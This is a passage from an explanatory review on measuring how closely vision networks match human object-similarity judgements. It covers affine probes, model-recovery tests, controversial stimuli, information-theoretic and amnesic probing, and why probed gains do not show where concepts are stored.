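The networks become more alike as the fit gains degrees of freedom. The 20 scores span 17 points without a fit and 9 with a full matrix. ViT-L/16 leads CLIP RN50 by 5.9 points before the fit and trails it by 0.3 afterwards. Among the ten added networks, SigLIP 2, EVA-02 CLIP and Perception Encoder have raw scores of 45.0%, 50.3% and 48.0%, but their probed scores all lie between 61.0% and 61.2%. The networks' geometries also converge, as correlations between their distances mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.5 before the fit and are much higher afterwards.

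Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery test with each kind of map, using the same kind to generate and predict the choices. As the maps became more flexible, accuracy on human choices rose and recovery fell. They describe this as a trade-off between predictive accuracy and identifiability, the ability to tell which model produced the data.

The high recovery rate without a fit doesn't show that the raw score would pick out the most human-like network. An unfitted model that generated the answers predicts every triplet exactly right, up to the random noise, so it can lose only through chance in the sample. No candidate has that advantage with human data.

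Most networks may not need a full matrix, since the thin map is on average as accurate as the full one with far fewer weights. There are exceptions, such as ImageBind, one of the added networks, which scores 53.4% with the thin map and 60.7% with the full one. If two maps predict people equally well, the smaller one is the safer choice for comparing models, although even a thin map lowers recovery compared with no fit.

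*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tests how a map's flexibility affects measured similarity, using artificial pairs of representations whose true correlation is known. It fits a map from one representation to the other and measures their similarity on new points. When the map can only rotate, the result is almost exactly right. A full linear map overstates the similarity by 0.063 on average. It raises true correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.40 and 0.75, which also brings them closer together, much as the probe does with the networks' scores.

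### How much fitting is fair

Requiring a model to match people without a fitted map would be too strict, because people don't match one another without one either. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) use such differences between individuals to decide which maps to allow. They look for the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's brain responses from another's as accurately as possible, and allow only those maps between a model and a brain. A model that needs a more flexible map differs from brains in a way that brains don't differ from each other.

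They judged candidate sets of maps by two standards: whether they aligned the same brain area across individuals, and whether they kept different areas apart. The first test used artificial "animals", which were copies of one network trained from different random starts. A linear map related the copies well before each layer's activation function (the step that turns a unit's summed input into its output) but less well after it. The best map therefore undid the activation function, applied a linear map, and applied the function again. It predicted almost as well as a far more flexible neural network and separated the layers better. An approximate version of this map also predicted best across 31 mice. In human brain scans, ridge regression did best on both standards. Soft matching, which pairs up units, did poorly on both because it was too strict to align the same area across people.

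Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between prediction and specificity. Avitan and Golan's result doesn't directly contradict this, because separating brain areas is a different task from identifying which of 20 networks produced a set of noisy choices. But the two papers disagree about how much stricter maps help. The results in *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) favor stricter maps. Wu's group compared 35 vision models and measured, in standard deviations, how much more similar models were within families than between them. Theoútcome was 3.95 for RSA, which involves no fitting, 3.59 for soft matching, 3.03 for rotations and 2.02 for free linear maps. Wu's group notes that different families may really have converged on similar representations, in which case a measure that separates them less isn't necessarily worse.

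In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) extend the test to human brain scans and again find that linear maps separate the regions less well than stricter measures. Thobani's group found the opposite using the same collection of scans. Thobani's group penalised large weights and Wu's didn't, which can matter a great deal with only 1,000 images. The groups also compared different sets of brain areas, so the disagreement is unresolved.

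Thobani's approach also implies that researchers should fit maps in both directions. Predicting brain responses from a model shows whether the model has the brain's features, while predicting the model from the brain shows whether it also has features the brain lacks. With human scans, the second direction separated models that were almost tied in the first. The affine probe goes in only one direction, but on THINGS a researcher could reverse it by predicting a network's activations from the VICE dimensions. A network with a lot of information that people ignore would then score badly. Whether a low score should count against the network depends on the research question, since a network can contain human concepts along with much else.

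The behavioural equivalent of an inter-animal map turns the average person's judgements into an individual's. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared such maps on ten datasets with about 20,000 raters. In the dataset closest to THINGS, a set of odd-one-out choices about faces, giving each person their own positive weights on shared dimensions raised accuracy from 58.8% to 65.0%. Estimating the weights took only 20 choices per person. Allowing a free linear map brought no clear improvement. The free map did help with ratings of artworks, because some people reverse the usual preference for figurative over abstract works. But two people with opposite tastes can still agree on which paintings are alike.

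If the result for faces holds for objects, differences between people justify stretching and shrinking shared dimensions but not mixing them freely. A diagonal map would stretch and shrink those dimensions without mixing them if each unit of a network corresponded to one human dimension, but this is rarely so. Matching a network to people therefore requires some mixing that matching people to each other does not. As a compromise, Attarian and colleagues, working with bird photographs, fixed the axes with principal components and fitted only positive weights. Avitan and Golan suggest similar constraints, including non-negative dimensions like those of VICE, and also suggest estimating a range of plausible weights instead of a single best value.

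### Triplets on which models disagree

Another remedy is to change the pictures. Networks A and B from the start of this section give different answers for the dog in the kitchen, the toaster in the kitchen and the cat on the lawn, so a single human answer favours one of them. If the dog were on the lawn too, both networks would pick the toaster, and no number of human answers to that triplet would separate them. Two good models may agree on most randomly drawn triplets. For this reason, *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes generating images on which models disagree.

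*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with the judgements of 864 participants, who ordered pairs of faces by how different they looked. The models shared one architecture but were trained on different tasks. No model predicted the judgements significantly better than any other on random pairs of computer-generated frontal faces, but two did clearly worse than the other four on pairs optimised to make the models disagree. In simulations where the correct model was known, the optimised pairs also identified it more often than random pairs did.

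The method didn't produce an overall winner. On photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people from photographs did best, but on computer-generated faces in varying poses, two quite different networks led. An earlier, smaller study, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), found a single winner on its optimised pairs, a network trained to infer the settings used to generate each face image. It also warns against treating accuracy on such pairs as an absolute benchmark. The pairs are unusual by design, so the scores are useful only for comparing models.

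Guo and colleagues deliberately fitted nothing to the human judgements, so their study doesn't show how well the method works with an affine probe. Fitting a probe could remove the disagreements between models that the stimuli were chosen for. With a probe, a researcher would first fit every network to ordinary triplets, then choose new triplets on which the fitted models still disagree, and score the models on people's answers without refitting. Avitan and Golan recommend this kind of adaptive selection, and think that choosing better triplets may matter at least as much as collecting more.

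### Ranking models and finding concepts

The recovery rates apply to one task and one set of candidates. Avitan and Golan don't extend them to brain recordings, for example, because those have many continuous values per image and a different kind of noise. A larger set of similar networks would lower the rates, and adding a few very different ones would probably raise them. The test also counts any loss, however narrow, as a failure.

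A more basic limit is that the true model was always among the candidates. In a real experiment it never is, because none of the networks is a human brain. A method that can't find the true model when it is present can hardly be trusted to find the nearest one when it is absent, but passing the recovery test doesn't guarantee that it will. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends reporting how similar brains are to one another alongside each model's score, which at least shows how close to a brain a model should be expected to come.

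The result makes the probed score much less useful for ranking networks by how human-like they are. A lead of a point or less means little, and a larger lead may partly reflect how easily a network adapts to human-like choices from any source. The broad patterns in the 2022 results are somewhat more reliable because they rest on many networks. But recovery often got the training objective wrong, so even a claim that one type of training produces more human-like networks needs other evidence, such as comparisons between networks that differ only in their training objective.

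Showing that a network contains a concept, by contrast, doesn't require it to outscore other networks. If a probe on DINOv2 separates animals from tools for new objects, and a probe on an untrained network doesn't, training has put usable information about that distinction into DINOv2. This remains true even if a probe on CLIP separates them equally well or better. The failures of recovery may arise partly because many networks contain the same distinctions in a form that a linear map can extract.

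Two networks can reach 56% accuracy by getting different triplets right, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that they contain the same concepts. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) addresses a similar problem in brain research by checking which dimensions of the brain's response each model recovers, and whether other people's brains recover the same ones. For THINGS, the regression onto the VICE dimensions serves a similar purpose. Its separate results for each dimension are more direct evidence of which concepts a network contains than the network's rank is.

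## What a large gain implies about where concepts are stored

An affine fit raises the odd-one-out accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 46.7% to 60.6%. Researchers often take a gain of this size as a sign that human-like concepts were in the network all along. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The fitted map predicts people's judgements about objects that the fit did not use.
2. An affine map adds no information about an individual image.
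3. The distinctions behind the predictions were therefore already in the representation.
4. The network therefore has the concepts.

An experiment can show that the map predicts new judgements, provided the researcher splits the data by object and the same probe does worse on an untrained network. The rest of the argument depends on what it means for a representation to contain a distinction and for a network to have a concept.

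### What the network supplies and what people supply

Information theory makes the claim about affine maps precise. Let T be a property of the object in a photograph, such as whether it is alive, and let R be the network's representation of the photograph. The mutual information between them is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all objects are alive, H(T) is 1 bit, and a representation that always reveals whether an object is alive has 1 bit of mutual information with the property. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R) for any function c. Wx + b with fixed W and b is such a function, so its output can't contain any information about a photograph that the representation lacks.

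The fitted map does contain information about people, however. W and b are fitted to hundreds of thousands of human choices, which determine how much each distinction counts. In the example of the dog, the cat and the toaster, the network provides each photograph's position on the background and animacy axes, and the human choices make animacy count more. If another group of participants sorted photographs by where someone took them, a fit to their choices would give more weight to the background and could predict new judgements equally well. Since the same representation could fit either group, any ordering of the concepts by importance after the fit comes from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about CLIP in 2023, writing that even hundreds of millions of captioned images do not give such a network a human-like overall organisation.

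The fit can also combine features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network has separate directions for fur, eyes and legs, but none for animacy. A weighted sum of the three would separate most animals from most tools, including animals left out of the fit. The probe would succeed even though the network had never combined these features into one concept.

### The pixels contain the same information

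*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applies the data-processing inequality to BERT. BERT computes its vectors from a sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence. We would therefore learn about language from a perfect probe, but not about BERT.

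The same reasoning applies to images. A vision network computes its representation from pixels, so the representation can't contain more information about whether something is alive than the photograph does. It may contain less, because pooling and units that output zero discard detail. A large gain therefore can't show that training added information about living things. Training can change the form of that information, which affects how well an affine probe can recover it.

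To illustrate the difference, suppose each image has two pixels, u and v, each equal to 1 or −1, and the object is alive when the pixels match. The four possible images are equally common.

| Image (u, v) | Alive? | Network output z = uv |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 1 |
| (1, −1) | no | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | no | −1 |

The pixels and z each have 1 bit of mutual information with the property. With z, the raw inner product already pairs the two living images, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × (−1) = −1. With the pixels, no affine probe can make the lifeless image the odd one out in both triplets that contain the two living images. The pixel vectors of the living images are opposites, so a matrix M = WᵀW always gives them a similarity of zero or less. The bias would have to compensate by making each lifeless image more likely to be the odd one out, but the lifeless images are also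 opposites, so a bias that does this for one has the reverse effect on the other.

The success of an affine probe therefore shows that the network has made a distinction accessible to a weighted sum. This matters because the next layer of a network usually starts with a weighted sum too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts this as a reason to use simple probes, but notes that ease of extraction is hard to define and leaves the definition to later work, such as Voita and Titov's use of description length.

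The paper's own measurements show that real probes measure how accessible information is. The researchers estimated how much information about parts of speech they could extract from BERT and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT contains at least as much of this information as fastText, because the word can be recovered from BERT's vector. Yet BERT's estimate was lower in six of eleven languages. The gap was largest in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty about parts of speech. The probe couldn't learn to extract all of BERT's information from the available data.

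### Readable and used

People who say that a network has a concept usually mean that the network's behaviour depends on it, not just that a probe can read it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a two-part standard. A researcher must be able to decode the information reliably, and changing the activity that carries it must change the system's behaviour in the expected way. The affine probe tests only whether the information can be decoded.

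Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its representations and seeing what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, testing for instance whether it uses information about parts of speech to predict words. They found that how well a conventional probe could read a property did not correlate with how important the property was to the task. Their experiments concern language, but a probe can also read properties from a vision network that the network does not use.

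A similar test of animacy would start with the direction the probe uses. If v is a unit vector in that direction, replacing x with x − (v·x)v removes the animacy coordinate and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, the dog at (3, 1) and the toaster at (3, −1) both move to (3, 0). The researcher would then pass the altered vectors through the network's remaining layers. If a classifier still labelled dogs and toasters correctly, it wouldn't depend on that direction for the task. CLIP's output has no later layers, so the researcher would instead check whether images still match their own captions.

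Such a test needs two controls. Removing any direction may disturb a network, so the researcher should also remove random directions with the same variance. A network may also encode animacy in several directions, so the researcher should check that a new probe cannot decode it from what is left.

### Why a used feature can have little effect on similarity

A network can depend heavily on a feature that hardly affects its raw similarities. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using small networks trained to compute two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries had an odd sum. The trained networks computed both properties perfectly on new lists.

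The two properties play the same role in the layer just before the output, since each determines one answer. But the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. Variance explained is the share of the spread among representations that is predictable from the property alone. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clusters separated by the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one.

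To estimate the effect on cosine similarity, suppose the vectors are centred and equally long, the shares are exactly 50% and 5%, and the remaining variance is unrelated to either property. The average cosines are then as follows.

| Two lists agree on | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| both properties | 0.55 |
| the easy property only | 0.45 |
| the hard property only | −0.45 |
| neither property | −0.55 |

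Agreement on the easy property raises the cosine by 1.00, and agreement on the hard one by 0.10. The imbalance is almost the same in the kitchen example, where the background accounts for 90% of the variance across the dog, the cat, the toaster and the wheelbarrow, and animacy accounts for 10%. If people judged similarity by the hard property, the network's zero-shot score would be low even though it computes that property perfectly. An affine probe could correct this by stretching the direction that encodes the property.

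Lampinen and colleagues also confirmed that one of these networks used both properties. For each property, they computed the difference between the representations predicted with it present and with it absent, then added multiples of this difference to each representation. Moving the representations along the hard property's direction reversed the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the easy one, unless the move was extremely large. Moving them along the easy property's direction reversed only the easy answers. The hard answers reversed after much smaller moves than the easy ones, as expected when the two groups lie close together. In the kitchen example, the dog crosses to the lifeless side after a move of just over 1, but to the outdoor side only after a move of just over 3.

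The same networks show that a property may be readable for reasons unrelated to training. A linear probe could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy on new lists.

Several things affect how much variance a property gets:

- **Learning order.** Networks usually learn easy properties first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
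- **The number of ways to compute the property.** A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These leave different patterns in the representation, so the variance is spread over more directions. When Lampinen's group counted every pattern of the relevant inputs and also trained the hard property first, the gap disappeared.
- **Frequency.** A property present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly.
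- **Architecture.** On artificial pictures of objects, plain convolutional networks gave the most variance to colour. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, gave the most to shape, even though colour was the easiest property for both to learn.

These biases are not universal. On pictures with three objects, colour and texture accounted for more of the variance in the ResNets' representations than shape did. One common optimiser produced a slight bias towards hard properties when combined with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. So we can't predict from a concept's difficulty alone how much it will affect a network's raw similarities.

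This mechanism could explain why CLIP has a low zero-shot score and a high probed one, but the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. A researcher could test the explanation on THINGS by measuring how much of a network's variance each VICE dimension explains. If it is right, concepts that people rely on heavily but that explain little variance should have low zero-shot scores and large gains from probing.

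The imbalance also affects comparisons between networks. Using representational similarity analysis, Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property didn't look particularly similar even to one another. Cosine similarity was biased in similar ways. A high raw similarity can therefore mean that two systems share their easiest features and little else.

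Interventions don't remove the problem completely. Researchers usually use regression or principal components to choose which directions to change, so they can overlook features with little variance. A large change along one direction may also mask other mechanisms that contribute to the same behaviour. So even if an experiment shows that an animacy direction controls a network's answers, other directions may control them too.

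A system may even use information that no simple probe can read. Lampinen's group gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step uses the hidden values, although the stored numbers look meaningless without the key. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way because such computation is too slow for many purposes, but the example shows that a network may use a concept even if its probed score is low.

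### Layers, directions and components

Asking where a concept is stored can mean asking which layer a probe reads it from, which directions it occupies within that layer, or which component supplied the information. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

When each layer computes its output only from the layer before, later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones. Saying that a concept is in a late layer therefore means that it becomes easy to read there. In Stable Diffusion, most concepts become easy to read in the second up-sampling block. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the best layers when comparing vision models with language models instead of with people. They took 1,024 pictures with captions and counted how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours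 of its caption. The overlap was highest between layer 21 of the vision model DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the best match, so scoring only those would have understated the agreement.

Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 principal components captured most of the agreement, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120 entries. In work on human judgements, the gLocal transform likewise changed CLIP mostly in its ten largest components. But in the small networks, the hard property was missing from the two largest components, so keeping only the largest components may discard a feature that the network needs.

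For an affine probe, the matrix M gives the directions and their weights, but the weights alone can mislead because a direction with little variance needs a large weight to have any effect. In the example, the probe diag(0.2, 2) gives the background a weight of 0.04 and animacy a weight of 4, which is 100 times as large. Multiplying these weights by the variances of 9 and 1 gives contributions of 0.36 and 4, so animacy counts about eleven times as much as the background after the fit.

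Finding the layer and the directions still doesn't show which component supplied the information. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, traced it through an image generator. Their prompts were 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear". Online workers had rated each noun from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as whether the thing is dangerous. The researchers fitted a ridge regression for each attribute at each layer of the CLIP text encoder, and at the bottleneck and output of the U-Net for each of 50 denoising steps. They tested each regression on held-out nouns.

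The probes' average error was lowest at the last layer of the text encoder, and significantly higher at both the bottleneck and the output of the U-Net at every denoising step. The bottleneck, which receives text features at each step, did better than the output. Braunstein's group concludes that the separately trained text encoder supplies the human-like content and that the denoising process acts as a "visual decoder". Someone who had probed only at the end of denoising might have credited the denoising network with learning the concepts, because 99.74% of the probes there predicted the ratings better than chance.

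The probe weights followed the same trend. In the text encoder, 3.7% of attribute pairs had related probe weights even though they were unrelated in people's ratings. At the U-Net's output, 20.2% did, which suggests that the attributes are harder to separate there.

The comparison somewhat favours the text encoder. The ratings describe a noun, while each generated picture adds a particular pose and background that the ratings don't cover. The probes' errors could therefore rise even if the U-Net represented the pictured object well. The study also found that attributes such as "do you love it?" had lower errors than physical ones such as "does it have corners?". This difference is harder to interpret, because attributes whose ratings vary little have low errors anyway. The comparison between stages doesn't have this problem, since it uses the same attributes throughout.

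The U-Net makes some information about objects readable from the picture alone. Linhardt and colleagues obtained a probed score of 54.5% without text, although they didn't test an untrained U-Net for comparison. Comparing runs with and without a prompt separates the picture's contribution from the text encoder's, which a single gain can't do.

### Four patterns of scores

Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 results include an example of each main pattern. "High" and "low" are relative to the other networks they tested.

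| Pattern | Network | Zero-shot | Probed | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, then high | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.71% | 60.64% | 13.93 |
| low, then low | ViT-B/16 | 42.02% | 47.89% | 5.87 |
| high, with little gain | VGG-13 | 52.24% | 55.84% | 3.60 |
| large gain to a middling score | RotNet | 39.83% | 50.82% | 10.99 |

CLIP's alignment is low zero-shot but high after affine probing, so many of the distinctions behind people's choices are linearly readable from its representations, but its raw geometry weights them differently than people do. Training may have left those weights arbitrary, or the distinctions may have little variance for the reasons above. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, or whether CLIP uses the distinctions to match images with captions.

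The vision transformer in the table scores low both zero-shot and after affine probing. It was trained to classify ImageNet photographs and is a different version from the ViT-B/16 discussed earlier. Linhardt and colleagues offer two explanations for Stable Diffusion's modest scores, and both apply here. Either the network represents the relevant dimensions poorly, or extracting them takes a more flexible map than an affine one. The two-pixel example fits the second explanation, since multiplying u by v solves a problem that no affine map can. Linhardt and colleagues also suggest that cosine similarity may be responsible for the low scores.

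A non-linear probe could help decide between these readings. Muttenthaler's group didn't try one in 2022 and listed this as a limitation. But a flexible enough probe could learn to recognise animals from the pixels by itself, so its success on the network's representation would prove little without the same controls on pixels and an untrained network. AligNet's success with ImageNet classifiers doesn't settle the question either, because the classifiers got much of their new structure from the teacher.

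VGG-13 has a high zero-shot score but gains little from the probe. It starts 5.5 points above CLIP ViT-L/14 and ends 4.8 points below it. Its raw geometry already gives reasonable weights to the distinctions it makes readable, so the probe has less to correct. Even after the fit, VGG-13 remains more than 11 points below the ceiling, so many distinctions are missing or not linearly readable. If its score were near the ceiling, a small gain would mean that the raw representation was almost complete. The difference between the two scores may also understate how much the probe helps, because the scores can come from different layers.

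RotNet's gain is three times that of VGG-13, but its probed score is only about halfway between chance and the noise ceiling. A network could reach that score by predicting people's choices as well as possible on 52% of the triplets and guessing on the rest, or by predicting moderately well on all of them. The first network would contain a few human distinctions in very readable form, while the second would contain weak traces of many. Regression onto the VICE dimensions can distinguish the two cases. Without an untrained baseline, the gain doesn't show that learning to detect rotation produced either kind of representation.

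### Whether image-text models already hold human concepts

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues went further in interpreting the low-then-high pattern, arguing that image-text models seem to have a "pre-existing representation" of the concepts people use to organise objects. They conjectured that networks trained on ImageNet may not. Their main reason was that a linear transform fitted to only 1,854 images was enough to give the image-text models a human-like organisation. The networks saw between a thousand and a million times more images in training.

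The small number of images makes it unlikely that the transform taught CLIP what animals or food look like. It is weaker evidence about how the concepts are organised, because there are millions of human choices about those images. The claim of a "pre-existing representation" is well supported if it means that the distinctions were linearly readable, since the fitted maps also worked on other people's judgements of other pictures. Removal experiments would be needed to support the idea that CLIP itself relies on these concepts.

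Image-text models and ImageNet networks differ in degree. After a fit, many ImageNet classifiers score about 56%, which is about two thirds of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. The image-text models score 60% to 61%, or about four fifths of the way. Many human distinctions must therefore be readable from ImageNet networks too, although the gap between the two groups is larger for particular concepts, such as sports equipment.

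Muttenthaler's group based its conjecture about ImageNet networks on other tasks, where the gLocal transform often failed to improve these networks' performance. The networks may lack the relevant concepts, or they may already give them suitable weights. AlexNet and the VGG networks have higher zero-shot scores than CLIP ViT-L/14, so they have less to gain from a transform that corrects the weights. A researcher could test the two explanations by checking whether the transform helps most on tasks that depend on concepts with low raw scores and high probed scores.

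The 2023 paper also considers why image-text training would produce the concepts without the human-like organisation. Captions may contain too little information about how broad categories relate, or the training objective may not use the information they do contain. Once training has pushed two groups far apart, their exact positions hardly affect the loss. The overall arrangement might then depend on the random starting weights. If so, copies of CLIP trained from different starting weights should differ much more in zero-shot scores than in probed scores.
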